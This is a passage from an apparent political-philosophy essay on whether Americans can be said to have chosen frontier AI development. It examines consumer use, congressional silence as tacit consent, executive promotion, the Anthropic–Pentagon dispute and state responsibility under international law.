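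Cordelli answers that a government's power to step in weakens as it comes to depend on private firms. Skilled staff leave for higher salaries, officials know less about the work they are meant to supervise, and firms can threaten to move their money abroad. She is writing about contractors, but Furendal makes a similar point about AI companies, whose economic importance can make some laws so costly that politicians stop considering them. Neither shows that American politicians have reached that stage with AI. Still, the reply shifts the argument from a choice of economic order made generations ago to Congress's present decision to leave the companies alone. Whether Congress has made such a decision depends on what it has done and failed to do, and on whether silence can count as consent.

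The other reply is that a stricter standard would rule out far too much. Americans never voted on cars or social media, yet it sounds odd to say that neither was their own choice.

Cars can meet this standard more easily than it seems. Congress paid for the interstate highways under an act of 1956 and ordered federal safety standards in 1966, and states license every driver. No vote introduced the car, but public decisions shaped the country around it, and Americans can fairly call the result partly theirs. Fewer public decisions shaped social media, apart from section 230, and little seems lost by saying that Facebook chose its own design. People can lawfully build and enjoy many things that their nation never chose. The question of whether the nation chose them comes up only when somebody offers that choice as an answer to outsiders who bear the harm. If Pacific islanders complained about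 exhaust fumes and Americans replied that driving was their national choice, that reply would deserve the same scrutiny.

### Clear words for momentous decisions

American courts already have a rule against reading large decisions into general language. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 Environmental Protection Agency rule that would have cut carbon emissions partly by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The agency relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act about the "best system of emission reduction". The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that these words did not authorise a reorganisation of the power industry.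 In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch connected the doctrine to self-government, arguing that the people's elected representatives should make such decisions.

A critic of premise 3 can use the same reasoning. If judges will not infer from general wording in a statute that Congress chose to remake the electricity sector, a columnist should hesitate to infer from Americans' general support for markets that they chose to build frontier AI.

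The analogy fails as law because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, while a company needs no statute to train a model. Justice Kagan noted in her dissent in the same case that the Clean Power Plan never took effect, but the power industry met its national emissions target anyway because market forces moved generation away from coal. The companies needed no permission to make a shift that the agency could not order. The doctrine could even help AI companies, since an agency that used an old statute to limit training runs might well have to point to clear language in it.

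The analogy works better as a guide to interpretation, because the authorship premise is also a claim about what somebody decided, but it is still open to dispute. Kagan argued that Congress uses broad language so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee, which is close to Hayek's argument about liberty. A defender who applies this reasoning to companies has to explain why it does not also give regulators wide powers over AI under existing statutes. He might reasonably answer that the law should presume private freedom and distrust official power. That would explain why OpenAI may act without asking anyone, but not how its act becomes the nation's.

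### Buying as endorsing

Another argument is based on consumer choice rather than the constitution. It holds that the many people who use ChatGPT have endorsed it by using it and spending money on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 34% of American adults said they had used it, about twice the share in 2023. Both figures will have risen since.

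The usage figures don't support the argument well. Two-thirds of American adults had not used ChatGPT when Pew surveyed them. If use were a vote, most of the voters would have been foreigners, since the United States has about 340 million people and Altman's figure was 800 million users. Even if every American adult subscribed, we could not infer from their purchases whether they accept the risk of a catastrophe, as a small example shows.

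In a hypothetical example, Maria pays $240 a year for a chatbot that is worth $600 a year to her, so she gains $360. She also thinks that developing frontier AI carries some chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, which she counts as a $1,000,000 loss to herself. The catastrophe would affect her whether or not she subscribes.

| Chance of catastrophe, in her view | If she subscribes | If she does not | Gain from subscribing |
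|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$360 | $0 | $360 |
| 1% | −$9,640 | −$10,000 | $360 |
| 5% | −$49,640 | −$50,000 | $360 |

The expected loss appears in both columns and cancels out, so Maria subscribes whether she thinks the risk is zero or one in twenty. But if she weighed only these two amounts in deciding whether frontier AI should be developed at all, she would say no at any risk above 0.036% ($360 divided by $1,000,000). Her subscription therefore doesn't show which answer she would give.

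One might object that Maria's $240 helps to pay for the risk. Suppose there are 100 million subscribers like her, the risk is 1%, and all of it is proportional to the company's $24 billion in revenue. If Maria cancelled, the risk would fall by one in ten billion, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. Subscribing would be sensible for each person, but if they all subscribed, each would bear an expected loss of $10,000 for a gain of $360. Adding AI's benefits to society, such as new medicines, doesn't help the defender, because Maria would get those without subscribing too. Polls find a similar split between people's own benefit from AI and their fears for society.

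Purchases do show that customers find a product worth its price, and a customer who moves to a company she considers safer signals to the market that safety matters to her. But *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (Blog of the APA, 2020) points out that Amazon's customers can rate products, complain and boycott but cannot vote on what the company does. The political scientist Allison Stanger also writes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that a user cannot take the history she has built up with one company's system to a rival. A customer who stays may simply not want to start again.

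### Writers on the laboratories' authority

Most academics who have written about the AI companies' authority find no public mandate for it. Furendal grants that voters influence AI indirectly, by electing politicians who set limits and fund research. But he concludes that the public has not authorised the companies' decision-makers, and that it isn't enough for their interests to match the public's. Stanger compares the companies to the East India Company, which collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions before the British Crown took over. Her example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model from general release and offer it to about 50 vetted partners. She thinks the decision may well have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made it without public deliberation.

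In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Abiri examines the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the values of its model Claude. He praises its seriousness and openness, but finds that, like a company's other internal rules, it lacks public authorisation. In 2023, Anthropic had asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model. Their list overlapped by roughly half with the company's own, and the resulting model showed less bias and performed equally well. Abiri complains that the 2026 document does not mention this experiment. The experiment may not have provided much public authorisation, since the company remained free to ignore the answers, but it does show that the company's judgement and the public's can differ.

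Defenders of private development rarely claim that the public chose it. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argues that free markets produce growth and that slowing AI would cause deaths. If he is right, that is a reason to welcome private development, but not to call it a national decision. Furendal replies that voters should decide what pace of progress is best, and adds that they might well choose a fast one.

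Liberals also defend private ownership on the grounds that it keeps a powerful technology out of the government's hands. Abiri recounts an episode that gives this argument some support. In February 2026 the Department of Defense told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, with no further limits. The company would not let it use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans at home. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American firm, and Anthropic sued. Many people will think the company was right, but Abiri thinks such questions should not depend on the courage of one chief executive.

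The episode is awkward for the free-enterprise argument whichever side was right. If a firm's lawful decisions carry the people's authority, then Anthropic's refusal was the American people's choice. But the department answered to an elected president, so there is at least as good a case for calling its demand the people's choice.

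## The argument that legislative silence is consent

Congress, not Anthropic or the Department of Defense, makes American law, and by early December 2026 it had passed no statute limiting the training or release of frontier models. Someone defending the authorship premise can argue that the American people, through its elected representatives, has therefore decided to let development go ahead. Members of Congress have heard the warnings about AI and have the power to regulate a national industry. They could have passed a general law, as the European Union did with its AI Act, but they left the companies alone.

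The argument from legislative silence is stronger than the appeal to free enterprise because the supposed decision is recent and concerns AI. It also avoids the problem of old permissions, because under Cordelli's test for acting in someone's name, the principal can ratify an act afterwards. A Congress that watches the companies for years without stopping them might be ratifying what they do.

Congress knows about AI development, so a critic can't reply that it overlooked the subject. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, mentions dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but doubted they would do so quickly. The argument therefore depends on whether a legislature makes a decision when it knows about something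 and does nothing.

### When silence is consent

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American political philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence amounts to consent while asking why anyone has a duty to obey the state. Locke had answered that people consent to their government, mostly tacitly. Simmons thought tacit consent was real but much rarer than Locke believed.

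In his example, Chairman Jones closes a board meeting by announcing that the next one, with compulsory attendance, will be on Tuesday at 8:00 and not at the usual time on Thursday. He asks whether there are any objections, and nobody speaks. By staying silent the members have given Jones a right he did not normally have, to move the meeting, and they now have to turn up. Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence this way:

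1. Awareness. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the silent person knows it.
2. A period for objecting. There is a definite and reasonable time for objections, and people know how to make them.
3. A clear end. People can tell when that time is over.
4. Easy means. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. No ruinous cost. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

If Jones had let members object only by cutting off an arm, or by resigning and losing their benefits, their silence would not have been consent. But a member who keeps quiet because Jones might not give him a lift to the station has consented.

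Consent here is an act rather than a feeling. A member can consent to the new meeting time while disliking it, and a member who would have liked it has not consented if Jones never asked. For the same reason, Simmons denies that voting is normally a sign of consent to the government. Many people vote without meaning to consent to anything. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's joke about a judge who claimed that the whole kingdom had given its "virtual consent" to the laws. Bentham has a sultan of Morocco tell his people that they have virtually consented too, since their laws come from their virtual representative, the sultan himself. Members of Congress, unlike the sultan, face elections, but the joke is still a warning against inferring a people's consent from the fact that someone represents them.

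Some philosophers find these conditions too strict. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, imagines a board member who daydreams through the announcement. His colleagues could reasonably tell him that he consented because he did not object, so for Edward, consent depends on whether the member is responsible for his silence, not on whether he meant anything by it. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut. *Consent ain't anything* (2016) goes further and argues that the absence of dissent is enough for consent, provided that people are in a legitimate position to know what is going on and have access to dissent. It applies this argument to organ donation.

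A defender of AI development would do well to adopt one of these looser accounts, but would still have to show that dissent was available. *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* is stricter than Simmons on this point, since it requires the burden of registering dissent to be insignificant, whereas Simmons requires only that dissenting not lead to extreme harm.

### What Congress's silence can mean

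A legislature has procedures for making decisions, so it can consent if any group can. In Jones's board meeting, one objection is enough to break the silence, so silence shows that nobody objected. In Congress, the silence lasts until both chambers have passed the same bill and the president has signed it or two-thirds of each chamber have overridden his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a bill that 59 senators support can die without a vote. The silence of Congress therefore shows only that not enough objectors agreed on one bill.

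The American dispute has mostly been about preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. A hypothetical Senate might split into three groups over it.

| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Federal rules, with stronger state laws left standing | No federal law | Federal rules that replace state laws |
| 35 | Federal rules that replace state laws | No federal law | Federal rules, with stronger state laws left standing |
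| 25 | No federal law | Federal rules that replace state laws | Federal rules, with stronger state laws left standing |

Of these 100 senators, 75 want federal rules for AI, but both bills fail, the first with 40 votes and the second with 35. The defender could correctly point out that a majority preferred no law to each bill, but 75 senators would still say that leaving AI without federal rules was a mistake. Reading the outcome as the Senate's considered view would attribute to the whole Senate an opinion that only 25 senators hold.

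American judges have disagreed for decades about whether a legislature's silence is consent. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the Supreme Court left professional baseball exempt from antitrust law, partly because Congress had considered more than 50 bills on the subject and enacted none, which the majority called "positive inaction". Justice Scalia rejected such reasoning in a 1987 dissent, writing that Congress may fail to act because it approves of the status quo, but also because it cannot agree on a change, or is unaware, indifferent or afraid. *Flood* is a respectable precedent for treating silence as consent, but Scalia's view seems the better guide, because no law would have passed in any of those cases.

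It is also unclear what Congress would be consenting to. On Simmons's definition, consent gives another person a right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Jones needed the board's silence to move the meeting, but OpenAI needed nothing from Congress to train a model. Joseph Raz's definition, which *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes, counts an omission as consent only if the person believes that it will change somebody else's rights or duties. It is hard to believe that members of Congress thought they were giving OpenAI a right it had lacked by not passing an AI bill. A defender can instead claim only that Congress decided to allow development, but then the decision ought to be somewhere in the record.

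### The federal record

The clearest federal vote on AI regulation concerned who should regulate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The senators certainly knew what they were voting on. They refused to stop the states from deciding, at a time when hardly anybody else in the United States was regulating frontier AI companies. This was neither a vote to permit frontier AI nor a deadlock, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress had chosen to leave the companies alone.

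President Trump then tried to achieve much of what the Senate had refused. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order was an attempt by one branch to stop others from deciding. It set no rule for frontier models and gave nobody a mandate to build them, which is a problem for a defender who may want to count it as the people's choice because Trump, too, had won an election.

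The administration also put pressure on individual states. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after a White House office told the Senate majority leader in a letter that the office was "categorically opposed". The letter may not have been the only reason the bill failed. In Colorado, legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Colorado law mainly covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring, not frontier training, but the episode shows that the federal government can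 influence state law without a federal statute.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It is the closest thing in the federal record to a positive policy of letting development proceed. But it was a request to Congress, and a president would hardly make one if he thought Congress's silence had already settled the question. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement under which federal law could implicitly displace state laws such as Colorado's. Butler's organisation replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. None of these federal actions was a statute.

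Meanwhile, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft from June by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years and required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

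On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed.

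On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act that replaced Section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the bill and override weaker ones. As of 29 November she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so she will have to reintroduce hers after 3 January 2027, when the new Democratic majorities take their seats.

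On 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), discussed preemption on a panel in Washington. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, Butler did not expect one to be signed in that time, and Schruers had doubts about how comprehensive any law would be.

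Deadlock explains most of this silence, but not all. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. So senators can form a large majority on a subject close to AI when they agree on the remedy. A defender of the consent argument may fairly say that senators cared less about training runs than about electricity bills. But that would be indifference, which is on Scalia's list and still isn't a decision.

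### Frontier laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws on frontier AI. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said these laws would be "federalized" under the June draft, with standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not let officials stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

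California has made something close to a real decision to permit frontier AI. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed a milder law. Elected officials considered frontier AI specifically, and they can change the law next year. One could plausibly say that Californians decided through their institutions to let frontier AI continue on condition that its developers disclose certain things. Those institutions meet most of the minimum requirements for an act of a people, though one can doubt how well Californians could inform themselves about the risks.

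However, the sovereignty defence is about all Americans, not only Californians. A federal nation can decide things through its states, as Americans do with driving licences, and the 99–1 vote suggests that the Senate wanted to let them do the same with AI. But the three states contain only about a fifth of the American population. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and a voter in Ohio who bears the same risk as a Californian has no say in electing California's government. Other state legislators evidently don't think the matter is settled either. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze.

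The American government is also in a weak position to cite these laws. The Australian minister could ask how it can present state legislation as the nation's choice when it sues to overturn one state's AI law and lobbies another state's senate against a frontier AI bill.

### The conditions applied

Congress meets the awareness condition only in part. Its members know in general terms that experts consider frontier AI dangerous. They know much less about particular models, because no federal statute requires developers to report incidents, a requirement the FRONTIER Act would add. The government's reviews of models before release are voluntary and partly classified. Most of what the public knows about the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September comes from OpenAI's own disclosure. Unlike Edward's daydreaming board member, who is responsible for missing the announcement, a senator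 is not responsible for missing something a company kept to itself. It was also never clear to senators or voters that doing nothing would count as agreeing.

There was no definite period for objecting. Nobody did as Jones did and put frontier AI to Congress with a deadline for objections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, which was more or less a request for such a period. Congress also moves more slowly than the companies. Between the June draft and Trahan's November changes, OpenAI released one flagship model and shelved the next. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to the length of the proposed freeze on state laws, but his remark applies equally to a Congress that takes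 years over one bill.

The period for objecting also has no clear end. Trahan can bring her bill back in January, and a later Congress can repeal it if it passes. This counts in favour of American institutions, since a people has to be able to change its mind, but it also counts against treating the silence so far as consent. Jones could not announce that everyone had agreed while two board members were still writing out their objections.

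Simmons asks only that people be able to indicate dissent without great difficulty. This condition is met, since a member of Congress can give a speech or introduce a bill, and a voter can write to her representative. But many people have objected, including through dozens of bills and a public request to postpone a recess, and a defender who calls Congress silent has to ignore these objections.

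Making an objection effective is much harder than voicing one. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that the usual inferences from silence assume an ideal world and fail for people who are systematically marginalised. Members of Congress are not marginalised in her sense, but new members who chair no committee have little influence over which bills reach the floor, and it would be odd to attribute the Speaker's schedule to them.

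Whether legislators can object without ruinous consequences depends mostly on money. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, played a large part in the 2026 races. One network, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework for AI. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026). Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each that year. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the network copied a cryptocurrency group that built up a large fund, punished candidates who favoured unwelcome regulation and gave money to potential allies in both parties. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million, and his company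 gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

Sledge calculates from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. He had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for a Manhattan seat in the House. HR NEWS puts the split at roughly $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million for him. Bores lost in June by about four points and said in his concession that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example".

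It is hard to tell how much the campaign against Bores mattered. The winner had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a committee backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The side that defended Bores also outspent the side that attacked him. Many observers thought the attacks helped him by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry.

After that, the networks became cautious. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million in cash. The candidate it spent most on in a contested race, the South Carolina Republican senator Darline Graham, lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, reports that the group intends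 to spend again in 2028. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed had lost. Donors may also be losing confidence. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays a report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million in September.

Lobbyists have also lost some fights. In May CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA's estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 rests on its own assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI. The estimate is ordinary advocacy, which legislators are free to discount.

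By Simmons's own test, the consequences of objecting were probably not ruinous for most members. Being outspent puts a member's seat at risk, which is worse than missing a lift to the station but less certain than forced resignation. The stricter test from the organ-donation debate is not met, because $8.2 million is a significant cost. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, argues that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of acting on AI safety at all. If she is right, some members stayed silent without having to be attacked. Public First's money doesn't solve this problem, because both sides in Bores's race drew on AI fortunes, which would be hard to square with Pettit's requirement that private lobbies not distort the public's influence.

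For ordinary voters, objecting costs almost nothing. But voters were not the people deciding whether to bring a bill to the floor.

### Deadlock under an accepted constitution

A defender can accept all this and reply that the people chose the legislative process. Americans accept a constitution with two chambers and a presidential veto, which its framers designed to make legislation difficult. If a proposal fails under those rules, Americans have agreed to accept that result. Stilz's account of self-determination supports this reply, since a constitution is the kind of rule for settling disagreements that she has in mind.

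The Senate's 60-vote threshold has a weaker claim to public consent than the parts of the legislative process set out in the Constitution. It is a Senate rule that a majority of senators could abolish, and few voters have ever been asked about it. But the House, the veto and the Senate itself would still make legislation slow without it, so this point does not defeat the reply.

The argument has more trouble showing that the rules turn silence into consent. When a jury can't agree, the defendant leaves court unconvicted under a procedure that nearly everyone accepts, but nobody reports that the jury found him innocent. Similarly, under the Constitution, companies may do whatever existing law allows when Congress passes no new law. But the free-enterprise argument relied on this same permission, which left the decision with the company.

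The reply also commits the defender to a conclusion he probably does not want. Congress has passed neither limits on frontier models nor a law preempting state regulation of them. If its inaction on limits means that the people has chosen to let companies build the models, then its inaction on preemption means that the people has chosen to let California, New York and Illinois regulate those companies. The president's task force would then have spent the past year working against the people's own choice.

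## State backing for private developers and the responsibility it brings

The president has been much clearer about AI than Congress has, so someone defending the authorship premise can point to the president instead. Americans elected a president whose administration promotes AI companies, buys from them and argues for them abroad. On this view, private work that an elected government supports so heavily has become national policy, and in a democracy national policy is the people's choice.

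The argument relies on what officials said and did on particular dates, so it is easier to check than an appeal to the Constitution. It holds only if the government's support includes some say over what the companies build. A government that claims the companies' work as the nation's own may also have to answer for the harm that work does abroad.

### Promotion

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle while they announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Two days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". By July the Department of Defense had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

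Officials have also spoken for the companies abroad. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. In November 2026 the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes as a shared security framework for AI supply chains. The signatories also promise to protect "private investment". Because Australia signed, Washington could tell the Australian minister that his own government supports the industry. But the declaration concerns matters such as smuggling, ports and energy, and signing it does not mean agreeing to let an AI model into a country's health records.

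So far this is a partnership in which the government chose a goal and the companies still choose which models to train and when to release them. American presidents have long promoted Boeing's aircraft to foreign governments, but when a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 over Oregon in January 2024 because bolts were missing, nobody considered the missing bolts the American people's choice.

A defender can answer that only the companies can achieve AI dominance, so a company that trains the most powerful model it can is doing what the policy calls for. This is a closer link than the free-enterprise argument could offer. Still, as in Cordelli's example of the jobs law, an act can match a mandate without carrying it out, and OpenAI would presumably have trained GPT-6 Astra even under a president with no AI policy.

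### The White House accord

The administration came closest to publishing terms for frontier developers in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). That day he also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, the two terms mean the same thing in law.

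*What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers. Each company runs internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, including some to stop the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

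The accord has no legal force of its own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Arnold & Porter see some indirect routes to enforcement. If a company broke its promise, regulators or private parties might sue it for unfair or deceptive practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had materially misled investors. The second route now applies to Anthropic. But both routes depend on a company's conduct contradicting its statements, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably be safe.

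The accord's wording makes it awkward to present as a national decision, because it leaves responsibility for safety with each company. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The White House still credits the progress to the country, in a statement the article also quotes, that "America is once again pushing the technological frontier forward".

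This is self-regulation witnessed by the president. It is at least public, unlike some of the administration's other work with the companies. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Voters could make a similar complaint, since they cannot choose a policy without being able to read it.

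### The dispute over Claude

The government came closest to giving a frontier company orders in its dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to give way. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he threatened either to cut the Pentagon's ties with the company and declare it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to military needs. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains that Congress passed the act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. The government had used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the supply of ventilators, but had rarely used it so openly against a company.

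The threats didn't fit together well, because one implied that Claude was too risky to use and the other that the government needed it. A defense official told Axios, "we need them and we need them now." Cordelli warned about this kind of dependence on private firms.

Hegseth carried out the first threat. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* points to a tension between that announcement and Hegseth's statement that Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months.

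In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the administrative record behind the government's actions as "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation it reviewed had no basis in the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under another statute that defines risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

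Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

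The designation looks more like state direction than any of the administration's other dealings with the companies. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reads it as the government asserting its historic role as gatekeeper of strategic technology. He wrote in March, before the courts had ruled, and he may be right about military AI. But Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the military could use a model, and did not ask for a say in how fast Anthropic trained its next one.

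The dispute also makes it harder to describe the companies' work as national policy. Four days after the appeals court agreed that Anthropic was a security risk, the company's leader signed the accord with the president. Anyone defending that description would have to explain whether the blacklisting or the partnership was the people's choice.

### When a company's act becomes a state's

Under international law, a government's involvement in private conduct can make that conduct attributable to the state, meaning it is treated as the state's own act. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

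The acts of a state's organs, such as its army or ministries, always count as acts of the state. Three further rules can make the acts of private companies count as well.

Article 5 applies to bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a private security firm whose staff work as prison guards. No American law gives AI companies public powers of this kind. That might change if Congress let company-hired auditors license models on the government's behalf, but the accord creates no licences.

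Article 8 applies when private people act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' killings and kidnappings. The court held that even decisive support, including help with choosing targets, was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

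By this test OpenAI's training runs are not acts of the United States. The US government has given the AI companies less than it gave the contras, and there is no sign that any official ordered or planned the run of 20 September. Some lawyers think the test is too strict. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "overall control" was enough for organised armed groups. But it still required specific instructions for private people outside such groups, so its looser test would not change the result here. The result might have been different if Anthropic had rebuilt Claude under a Defense Production Act order, since the company would then have been following government instructions.

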